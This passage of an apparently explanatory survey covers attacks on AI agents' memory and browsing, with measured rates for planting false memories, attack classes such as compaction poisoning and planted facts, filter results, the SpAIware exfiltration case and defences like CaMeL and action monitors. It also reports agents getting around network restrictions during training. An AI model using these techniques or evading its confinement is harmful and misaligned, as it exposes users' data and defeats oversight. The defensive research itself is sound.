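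The researchers wanted one template that would work with many documents and many false memories. They had one model propose templates and another explain why those templates failed, and repeated this until they had a reliable template. They then tested it on 700 combinations of document and false memory.

They measured storage, retrieval and use separately. To test retrieval and use, they placed false memories among ordinary ones and began a new session without the document. The table shows results for assistants where the model itself decides what to save. The last two columns cover only sessions where the false memory was in the model's context and the user's request was on a related subject.

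| Model | Preference stored | Action stored | Preference used | Action used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude was much less likely than the other models to store an instruction about actions, but once the false memory was in place, Claude followed the memory in 60% of related tasks. It resisted mostly by refusing to save the memory, while the other models more often failed to save one without refusing.

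The subject of the later request mattered even more than the model. When the request was related to the false memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time. For unrelated requests, it retrieved the false memory only 3% to 18% of the time, and even then the memory rarely affected the result. A false memory planted to influence a user's shopping is therefore likely to be retrieved when the user asks the agent to shop.

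According to the paper's abstract, false memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, but this range covers only cases where the agent had retrieved the false memory. Over the whole sequence, with related requests, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model.

The software around the model also affected how many false memories an assistant stored. When a separate program read the conversation and decided what to save, as happens in some assistants, GPT-5.5 assistants stored 75.0% of the false preferences instead of 99.8%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory instructions of a Claude or Gemini assistant. The rates in the table therefore reflect both the model and its software.

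Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents was a weak defence, and GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false preferences. An automatically improved warning cut the rate to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when the researchers adapted the attack to the new warning. The same adaptation raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stored almost none of the false preferences under the improved warning, even when the attack was adapted to it.

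### Four ways into memory

An agent can save something without receiving an instruction to save it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels, which are the different ways that information gets into long-term memory:

- **Direct command.** The agent reads an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides what qualifies.
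- **Compaction.** The software summarises the session when the context fills up or the session ends, and saves the summary.
- **Learning a procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a skill that it can reuse.

Nine weaknesses let an attacker use these channels. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of who supplied each piece of text. Two more are in the developer's written instructions, which are often vague about what to save and don't tell the model to treat outsiders' text differently when it writes a summary.

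The remaining five belong to the surrounding software. It stores entries without checking them, mixes text from all sources in one context, and lets an attacker use a long document to choose when compaction happens. It also saves new skills without inspecting them. Some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a malicious step can become more firmly established.

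Dash and colleagues use these channels and weaknesses to define six classes of attack. An explicit command tells the agent to save something. A conditional command takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes". Compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several places so that it comes across as important in the summary. A planted fact looks like useful information, a false precedent looks like the record of a successful past task, and a poisoned procedure teaches the agent a skill that includes a malicious step.

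Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks. The researchers tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings and GPT-OSS-120B as the model. They first checked whether the agent stored the attacker's content, which they call attack success. They then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the stored content influenced the agent. They calculated this second rate only from attacks that passed the first check, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that passed both.

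| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Used once stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Used once stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59% |
| Planted fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |
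| Poisoned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36% |

The two rates can rank attacks in opposite orders. On OpenClaw, conditional commands reached memory almost four times as often as explicit ones but, once there, were much less likely to affect a later session. Over both stages, the two classes succeeded about equally often.

Both agents used the same model, so the difference between them must come mainly from their software. The features that help Hermes remember things for its user also help an attacker. Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and places its saved memory in the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search.

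These results don't show how often a browsing agent would pick up a payload by itself. In the web tests, the researchers gave the agent the page as a block of text labelled as untrusted instead of having it use a browser. They also tested only one model, so the ranking of attack classes could differ on others.

### Planted facts without instructions

The planted-fact class is the hardest to fit into the usual idea of prompt injection. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide states that users normally stay connected by re-entering their Wi-Fi password at a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker. The guide doesn't tell the agent to save anything or send anyone to the address, but the agent may store the statement because its developer told it to remember useful information.

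Later, the user might ask why the Wi-Fi has stopped working. The agent retrieves the false claim about the network, treats it as fact, and recommends the attacker's page. The agent is trying to help throughout, and each step would be right if the claim were true.

A planted fact is therefore more like false information than like a hijacked command. A filter would need the network's real address to recognise the planted fact in the guide. The link becomes suspicious only when someone compares it with the official address or asks where the agent learned it.

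Some examples are less clear. Dash and colleagues also include false statements about the user, such as an email claiming that the user wants to skip authentication steps. This is phrased as a fact but works much like an order, and a filter could reasonably flag any outside text about the user's security settings as suspicious.

An attacker might also spread harmful content across several memory entries. Yang and colleagues cite MemPoison, a 2026 benchmark in which filters accepted some entries that became harmful only when an agent retrieved them together.

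### Testing prompt-injection filters on memory attacks

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing filters for prompt injection could detect the attacks in MPBench. They divided the attacks by how visible the signs were. They classed explicit commands, conditional commands and compaction poisoning as strong-signal attacks, and the other three classes as weak-signal because their text looks like ordinary content. They also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning.

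| Filter | All attacks detected | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
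| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor performed best overall. It uses a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the models used in PIGuard and CommandSans, but it still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks, and CommandSans detected more attacks while flagging far fewer harmless inputs. Still, none of the filters detected even half of the weak-signal attacks. The researchers conclude that retraining didn't meaningfully help and that the weakness is structural. Their results only partly support this, because they leave open how much more training could improve a filter.

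The test also measured only whether a filter recognised the text, not how many of the missed attacks would have reached memory. Few planted facts reached memory on OpenClaw, so a missed attack there would usually matter less than one on Hermes.

### Attacks on shipped products

Most of the evidence about commercial products comes from researchers attacking their own accounts. *Hidden in Memory* reports manual tests on the public websites of three assistants, using some of the attacks that had succeeded in its main experiments. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25.

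These results show that the attack works outside a simulation, but they aren't typical success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. This selection matters especially for Claude, which in the main experiments had rejected most of the false memories about actions. The reported live results cover only storage, so they don't show whether the assistants would have acted on the memories later.

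In October 2025, the security vendor LayerX reported a forged request that reached ChatGPT's memory without a model deciding to save anything, so better judgement about what to remember wouldn't have stopped it. The report came out as the Atlas browser launched, but the memory belonged to the user's ChatGPT account, so the possible effects weren't limited to one browser.

Dash and colleagues cite three other cases as real-world incidents, but two are researchers' accounts of what an attacker could do. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that used what he called delayed tool invocation. In October 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on planting lasting instructions in an agent's memory on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

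The third is a February 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender security team, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. It concerns recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants a memory to make an assistant favour a particular product or company. Its title describes the practice as being on the rise, so it comes closest of the three to reporting actual attacks. Zou and colleagues gave their malicious seller the same motive. A user whose assistant kept recommending the same company might never suspect that a web page was responsible.

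## Classifying attacks by stage or by the trust boundary they cross

Attackers usually poison an agent's memory to get something else, such as sales or the user's data. Some researchers therefore divide an attack into stages, from first contact with the agent to the final harm, and treat persistence as one of them. Others look for the trust boundary the attack crossed, the point where untrusted text gained authority it should not have had.

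### The promptware kill chain

Security teams have long described break-ins as a series of steps. Lockheed Martin published a well-known version, the cyber kill chain, in 2011. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to applications built on language models. It defines promptware as text, images or audio that work like malware by making an application's model misuse its permissions. Prompt injection is only the first of the paper's seven stages.

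They applied the scheme to 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many they judged to include each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model's context, for example through a web page | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's safety training or the developer's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The payload gets the model to reveal which tools and data it can reach | 1 |
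| Persistence | The payload stays somewhere the application will read again | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications, agents or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The application leaks data, spends money or does some other harm | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes before entry in a conventional break-in but after it in an attack on a web-browsing agent, because an attacker who posts a malicious page may not know which application will read it. Attackers can also skip or combine stages. For example, they don't need a jailbreak if the model would normally do what they ask, which helps explain why the AgentBait pop-ups worked so well.

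Two attacks on ChatGPT from 2024 show the advantage of this approach. In September, a web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an attacker. In October, another attack planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands. Both have the same duration level because they last into one user's later sessions. But the second attacker could change the instructions at any time. Blocking the GitHub page would have ended that remote control, even with the poisoned memory still in place.

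A defender can try to break the chain at any stage. An application is at less risk if an attacker who gets in can't leave anything behind, reach other applications or trigger a harmful action. Brodt and colleagues match defences to stages; against persistence, for example, the application can ask the user before writing to long-term memory. They found that most work had gone into the first two stages. They list three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

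They also conclude that attacks are using more stages over time. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 onwards. However, the researchers chose prominent cases, and many were demonstrations whose creators decided how far to take the attack. Applications also gained memory and more tools during this period. Of the 22 attacks with at least four stages, 17 included persistence, so that one stage accounts for much of the increase.

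### Two kinds of persistence

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways for a payload to return. In retrieval-dependent persistence, it stays in an email, document or other data source until a search finds it. In retrieval-independent persistence, it is stored in a memory that the application adds to every conversation, such as ChatGPT's saved memories.

This adds detail to the duration scale, because two payloads may both last for months while one returns only when the user makes a related request. In tests by Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw retrieved memories only when they related to the user's request, while Hermes loaded its memory into every session.

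The researchers say that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees that the payload will return. The payload may still fail when it does. Even in Hermes, most of the stored false precedents had no effect on the later session. Many agents fit neither description exactly, because they have their own long-term memory but search it before each task.

The term "persistence" covers different lengths of time. Its definition refers to surviving across sessions, but the 17 attacks include one on Microsoft Copilot that lasted a single session. A developer who wants to know whether ending the session will stop an attack still needs the duration scale.

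### How MITRE and OWASP classify poisoned memory

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts techniques under 16 tactics. A tactic is a goal of the attacker, and several tactics have the same names as stages in the kill chain. Under persistence, the attacker tries to "maintain their foothold via AI artifacts or software".

Poisoning an agent's memory is one form of a broader technique that MITRE calls *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. By manipulating the context an agent's model uses, an attacker can "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from MITRE's catalogue, lists the technique under persistence.

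MITRE divides the technique into two subtypes. *Memory* covers changes that carry over "to future chat sessions", and *Thread* covers changes that "persist for the remainder of the thread". The catalogue therefore classifies attacks mainly by stage, then by something close to duration.

The two subtypes don't correspond exactly to one session and many sessions, since a thread can continue over several. Thread poisoning can also affect more people than memory poisoning. In MITRE's example of an agent in a Slack channel, one person's malicious message can change how the agent responds to everyone else, while MITRE's entry on memory describes a database that belongs to a single user.

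Another technique is to change an agent's configuration files. These changes can outlast the agent and affect every other agent that uses the same files, so a lasting payload may be in configuration files as well as in persistent memory.

PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memories with Prompt Injection* records a complete attack as seven steps that use six techniques. A researcher hid instructions in a shared Google document, and ChatGPT stored false facts after a user referred to the document. A single label such as "memory poisoning" would leave out most of the seven steps.

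OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications has separate entries for hijacked goals and poisoned memory. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, "Agent Goal Hijack" is first in the 2026 edition and "Memory & Context Poisoning" is sixth.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a security vendor's summary, distinguishes goal hijacking from memory and context poisoning. In goal hijacking, attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input to change its intended goals. In memory and context poisoning, they corrupt document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger risky behaviour "across sessions or agents".

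These definitions identify goal hijacking by what the attacker changes, and memory and context poisoning mainly by where the payload is. A stored rule to forward every invoice to an outsider fits both categories. An ordinary prompt injection may also fit both, because it changes the agent's goal from inside the context window. The overlap matters little in a checklist of risks, but it would make incident counts for each category hard to interpret.

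### Untrusted data that gains authority

Untrusted text on a web page becomes dangerous only when it can control what the agent clicks, be stored as a preference, or make the agent send private data to another site. From this point of view, attacks on perception, memory and action are all the same failure, because each gives untrusted data authority.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, develops this argument in detail. The researchers propose treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. The model can request an action, but separate software called a reference monitor checks the request against a security policy. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can extend its permissions.

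The monitor has to check every way the agent can affect something outside the model, including files, network connections and stored data. Saving a memory therefore needs permission, just as sending an email does.

An attack on OpenAI's Operator shows what happens without such checks. The agent followed a link from a GitHub issue to the attacker's page. Following instructions on that page, it opened a settings page on another site where the user was logged in. It then copied the user's personal details and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page.

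The agent got around the same-origin policy by reading and typing as a user would. According to Wang and colleagues, agentic browsers keep an interaction history in which text from different sites can end up together, even though the browser itself keeps the sites apart.

The boundary approach also covers failures without an outside attacker. In 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards and restricted their network access. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around those restrictions and communicate with one another. Nobody had planted a malicious page, so a scheme that starts with one can't classify the incident. A boundary analysis identifies the shared service as an inadequately secured route.

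The incident also supports an objection to this approach, that capable agents will find gaps in whatever confines them. The researchers reply that these protections failed because they were incomplete, not because containment is impossible. They admit that building a complete boundary is difficult, particularly around large shared services.

### Three mechanisms for enforcing the boundary

The researchers propose three mechanisms and describe unsolved problems with each.

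**Separating instructions from data.** Operating systems can prevent an area of memory from being both writable and executable. This makes it harder for an attacker to enter data that the computer then runs as code. A language model's context has no such division between instructions and data.

A strict division would also prevent some useful behaviour. An agent may need to learn how a service works from its documentation, or follow a link it finds on a page. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop every attack, because an agent can act on false data that contains no instruction. The planted Wi-Fi address described by Dash and colleagues works this way.

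**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions its current task requires. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. But a browsing agent might buy a phone case in the morning and edit a work document in the afternoon, so someone has to turn each request into precise rules, which may have to change as the task develops.

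Ideally, the user's request and the formal rules would permit the same actions in every situation. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Using another language model to write or enforce the rules doesn't solve the problem, since that model can also make mistakes or be compromised by an attack.

Explicit rules have an important advantage over training. If the monitor works correctly, making the rules stricter never permits something they previously blocked, whereas retraining a model could lead it to allow something it previously refused.

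Products differ in how much they disclose about these controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet continued by itself once started. Apart from measures against prompt injection, the survey found no documentation of sandboxing or other containment for Comet, though Perplexity may have had controls it didn't document.

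An agent may be allowed to use a website without being allowed to send it everything the agent knows. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks it before the data leaves. A browsing agent could label text with the site it came from.

The difficulty is that a model mixes everything it reads. If the context contains pieces of text $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $L$ gives the labels of each piece, the only safe assumption at present is

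$$L(\text{output}) = L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \cdots \cup L(x_n)$$

The agent's output carries every label in its context. Suppose an agent finds the user's delivery address in an email and then opens a shop's website. Everything it writes after reading the email carries the email label. A rule against sending email data to shops would therefore block the agent from entering the address, and also from clicking "Add to Cart".

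This problem has been called label explosion. One possible solution is to remove a piece of text from the context and measure how much the agent's actions change. If they hardly change, the output may not need that text's label. Another is to allow specific exceptions, such as releasing the delivery address to one shop for one order. The software could also treat certain outside text as trusted for a limited purpose. A digital signature can help by confirming who wrote the text, but not that it is true or safe.

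The researchers predict that the three mechanisms together would eliminate a large share of attacks. They base this on an analysis of eleven past attacks and have not tested a working system, so the prediction depends on solving the problems they describe.

### Attackers inside the browser

An attacker can use a browser extension instead of a web page. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that extensions run inside the browser's trusted process. Besides altering pages, they can intercept network requests and access cookies if the user grants permission. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that a flaw in Anthropic's extension allowed any other extension to hijack the user's AI.

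Classification schemes based on malicious content, such as the one by Franklin and colleagues, struggle with malicious browser extensions, because an extension can attack an agent on a page whose owner has done nothing wrong. Searching the original page for hidden text wouldn't detect the extension.

A boundary analysis involves deciding whether one extension should be able to send commands to another, which depends on where the designer draws the boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that the attacker has not compromised the trusted components. If a designer treats the whole browser as trusted, a malicious extension is already inside the boundary.

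### One attack under four schemes

The September 2024 attack on ChatGPT known as SpAIware is a good test of the four approaches because it both planted a memory and sent out data. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how it worked in the macOS app.

The attack began when ChatGPT read an untrusted page or document containing instructions to save a memory. That memory made the app send the attacker everything the user typed and every ChatGPT response, including in future sessions. The app sent the text as part of a request for an invisible image. OpenAI fixed the macOS app the week before the post appeared.

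| Scheme | Class of the attack | What the class shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Memory and action | The memory store and the route out both need attention | How long the leak continues |
| Duration | Later sessions of one user | Ending the conversation won't stop the leak | How the payload got in and how the data got out |
| Stage | Initial access, privilege escalation, retrieval-independent persistence and actions on objective | The order of events, with no remote control or spread to other users | Which component should have refused the memory |
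| Trust boundary | Untrusted text changed trusted memory, and private data reached an untrusted server | Two places that needed a check | How much time passed between the two events |

SpAIware fits only loosely into the target class of latent memory poisoning. Franklin and colleagues define that class as poisoning that takes effect only during a particular later task, but SpAIware's planted memory affected every conversation. The kill chain records this difference by classifying SpAIware's persistence as retrieval-independent.

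Applying the boundary scheme also takes judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three violated principles in its discussion of SpAIware: protection of trusted components, least privilege and secure information flow. It includes least privilege because the app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request required it. However, the paper's summary table omits that principle.

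### Deciding what to repair first

A developer who prefers to classify attacks by target could object that a boundary analysis doesn't identify which component to repair first. The paper's table supports this objection. It marks all eleven attacks as failures of secure information flow, so that label can't help a developer choose among them. The table marks the other principles less often, with least privilege in six attacks, incomplete checking of requests in three, and tampering with trusted components in two.

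To defend against SpAIware, a developer could try to remove instructions from web pages, require approval for new memories, or restrict requests for outside images. A boundary analysis explains why each measure might help but doesn't rank them. A map of components at least connects each measure to a part of the product, and often to the team responsible for it.

Classifying an attack by stage or trust boundary can still point to the wrong cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that failures often come from interactions between models, memory stores, outside services and user interfaces, which can hide the root cause. In SpAIware, the data left through an image request, but instructions stored in memory kept the leak going.

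What to fix first also depends on which harm the developer most wants to prevent. Blocking the image request would have stopped this leak, but an attacker could still have used ChatGPT's memory to bias its recommendations. A web page might still have caused a leak within a single session if the developer had protected only the memory, though that would have prevented the lasting leak. OpenAI's 2024 fix didn't end memory poisoning, since ChatGPT still stored false memories in the later manual tests in *Hidden in Memory*.

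## Does the target tell a defender what to use?

Classifying attacks by target helps a defender most if each class has its own remedy. Chen and colleagues claim that each does, because errors in perception, decision and execution "do not respond to the same controls". Kim and colleagues argue that defences for single components can't secure an agent by themselves. Researchers who focus on trust boundaries go further and expect a few general mechanisms to cover every class.

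The phone-case attack is a convenient test because small changes move it from one class to another. In the original version, the seller uses a hidden screen-reader label to instruct the agent to send the user's address and order history to another site. The seller could instead put that instruction in the visible description, or leave it out and lie about the phone case. If each class has its own remedy, these three versions should need three different defences.

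### Cleaning and comparing pages

Several defences act before the model reads anything. Franklin and colleagues propose source filters, which judge a site's credibility, and reputation systems, which score sites by the malicious content they have hosted. A source filter could keep an agent away from a new site set up to steal data, but it would do little against a review planted on a reputable site. It might also block honest small shops that have no record yet.

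Removing hidden text is more precise. The software drops code comments, transparent text and page metadata before it builds the observation. In Verma and Yadav's test of hidden instructions, those three places held 39 of the 41 successful attacks on Llama 4 Scout, so removing them would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agent would lose little, since few tasks depend on comments or transparent text.

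Screen-reader labels are harder to deal with because an agent that reads the accessibility tree may need them to identify the button that submits a form. Deleting every label would stop the hidden version of the phone-case attack but would also break many ordinary tasks.

A defender can also compare the page's code with the rendered page. Software reads the words in a screenshot and looks for text in the code that doesn't appear there, which can expose invisible text or a font with swapped characters. But ordinary pages contain a lot of text that isn't on screen, such as the items in closed menus, so the comparison will raise false alarms. It also adds an image-reading step to every observation.

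This comparison doesn't detect cloaking, because the agent's text and screenshot match. A defender could fetch the page again as an ordinary visitor, but this works poorly for pages that require a login or change on every visit. Franklin and colleagues warn that if agents had to identify themselves to websites, attackers could use that information to decide who receives the payload.

Cleaning and comparison only work if the attacker hides the instruction. If the seller moves it into the visible description, neither method will detect it.

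### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier that flags incoming text resembling a planted instruction. Anthropic runs detectors it calls probes on web pages and other tool results before its Claude models act on them. Microsoft combines a detector called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

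A detector can flag the phone-case instruction whether it appears in the label or in the visible description, so it covers attacks that the target scheme puts in separate classes.

How well a detector works depends on the setting. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests against an automated attacker that improves through practice. In coding tasks, the detectors, called probes, reduced the attacker's success rate against the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% of attempts, a drop of about 70%. In computer-use tasks, where the model operates a graphical interface, they reduced it from 7.14% to 5.11%, a drop of less than 30%.

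Detectors also tend to miss attacks whose text looks like ordinary content, as Dash and colleagues found when they tested filters on memory attacks.

False alarms cost completed tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless observations and that a task involves 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

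or 18% of ordinary tasks. The damage then depends on whether the software removes the suspicious passage or stops the whole task.

### Checking claims and citing sources

A lie about the phone case needs a different defence, such as a consistency check, which compares a page's claims with information from elsewhere, such as the user's instructions or another site, before the agent relies on them. SUPERVISOR, the defence against AgentBait, works this way, though its test tasks supplied the facts it needed.

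A model given more sources still needs them checked, since a single false passage among ten misled many of the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. The software has to look for disagreement between sources as a separate step and decide which one to believe. This fails when the attacker is the only source, such as a seller describing the material of its own product. Each extra lookup takes time and may lead the agent to another malicious page.

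Franklin and colleagues also recommend that agents cite their sources in a form users can verify. Citations act at the end of the loop, when the agent gives its answer. A user who follows the citation may find that the phrase "industry-standard" came from the seller. But the citation comes too late if the agent has already bought the product, and it doesn't protect users who never open it. Franklin and colleagues report no measurements of how much citations help.

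The target matters most to the choice of defence when the attack is on reasoning. If the seller merely lies about the case, the page contains no instruction for a detector to find. The user also asked for the purchase and chose the site, so a permission system would allow every step. Checking the claim is the only defence discussed here that addresses the lie.

### Training the model

In adversarial training, a developer includes attacks in the model's training data and teaches the model to continue with the user's task despite them. The defence acts when the model decides what to do with the text it has read, so it can work on both hidden and visible instructions. It adds no checks while the agent is running.

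*A Survey on Agentic Security* objects that this approach trusts the component under attack. It also reports that stronger defences against injection consistently reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

Resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test but 29.7% in its browser test. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 0.31% and 0.93%, so the browser test's difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Letting Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

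The survey reports a similar gap on BrowserART, a benchmark that tests whether models carry out harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 12% as a chatbot to 74% as a browser agent. A developer who trains a model on attacks in chat or coding therefore still needs to test it in a browser.

### Separating the plan from the page

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan. For the phone case, it would work roughly like this:

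1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program to search the shop, choose a suitable case and buy it.
2. Another model reads the pages and extracts values that the program needs, such as a price or product number. This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action, for example that the user's address may go only to the shop.

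The seller's instruction can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the page. The model that reads the page might obey the instruction, but it can only return a value to the program. Hiding the instruction or making it more persuasive doesn't change this.

CaMeL doesn't verify that the values are true, so a seller could still win the sale with a false description. Kim and colleagues call a related attack malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies harmful data, such as a value for a payment, without giving an instruction.

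The design suits tasks with predictable steps, but browsing is often unpredictable. The planning model may not predict that the shop will ask for a colour or open a dialog. If it reads the page to revise the plan, the attacker's text can reach it again.

The survey reports that IPIGuard, a related defence that uses a graph of how tool calls depend on one another, reduced attack success to below 1%. The defended agent completed 67.7% of ordinary tasks and used 14,605 tokens (word fragments) and about 14 seconds per task. Without the completion rate for an undefended agent, we can't tell how many tasks failed because of the defence.

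*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents to browsers, which suggests a looser arrangement. A web page can load code from elsewhere, but the browser can restrict what that code may do. Similarly, an agent might follow a help page's instructions for filling in a form without gaining permission to open other sites. This is harder to do for agents because the source of an instruction is hard to establish, whereas a browser can usually identify the address a script came from.

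### Limits on actions

The remaining defences act after the model has chosen an action but before the browser carries it out.

**Site limits** restrict which sites a task may touch. If a shopping task can use only the shop and its payment service, the agent can't submit the user's address to the attacker's form, no matter what persuaded it to try. The limit doesn't help when the harm happens on a permitted site, as in the WASP attacks that used a GitLab post to change the user's GitLab account. It also hinders open-ended research, because the user can't list the necessary sites in advance.

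A limit has to cover every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. Its developers had mistakenly exempted a network-testing command, and a planted instruction caused the agent to leak secret keys through it.

**User confirmation** makes the agent ask before it posts, pays or sends something. This can stop an attack from any class if the user recognises that the action is wrong. It doesn't prevent harm that needs no approval, such as a biased summary, and it requires the user to be present. According to the survey, people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically, which human-in-the-loop traps exploit.

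**Action monitors** use a classifier or another model to check each action the agent proposes. This check doesn't depend on whether the instruction came from a label or a visible description, but it may allow harmful actions that resemble the user's task, as many of AgentBait's did.

Monitoring also takes time. According to the survey, a monitor called GuardAgent achieved 81.4% accuracy, using 6,116 tokens and 6.3 seconds per task. Monitors can raise many false alarms, and one built on the same model family as the agent may share the agent's weaknesses.

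### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic's browser test combines a detector with an action monitor. It has 129 environments that the models never saw in training, with ten attack attempts in each. Professional testers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model would always see them. A program checked whether each attack succeeded.

The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser, with and without a set of safeguards called auto mode. Auto mode uses probes on incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The results below are for models that reasoned at length before acting.

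| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Opus 4.8 result suggests that checking actions is very effective. Anthropic doesn't report how the probes performed alone in the browser, but in its coding and computer-use tests they let through between 24% and 72% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against this model. If they let through 24% in the browser, the action classifier would have had to stop about 99% of those to bring the rate down to 0.08%. This is only an estimate, because the probes may work better in a browser.

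The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result as a possible solution to the problem. The test is too small to establish that. When none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Attempts in the same environment aren't independent, so it is safer to count environments:

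$$\frac{3}{129} \approx 2.3\%$$

Attackers might therefore still succeed in up to about 2% of similar environments within ten attempts. Real attackers may also find situations unlike any in the test. The results don't include how many ordinary tasks auto mode interrupted, so it is unclear how much it inconveniences users.

Improved safeguards also accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks in an earlier test. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for its browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. The tests differ, so the 8.0% here and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 don't show that the newer model was worse at resisting attacks.

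### Outside tests

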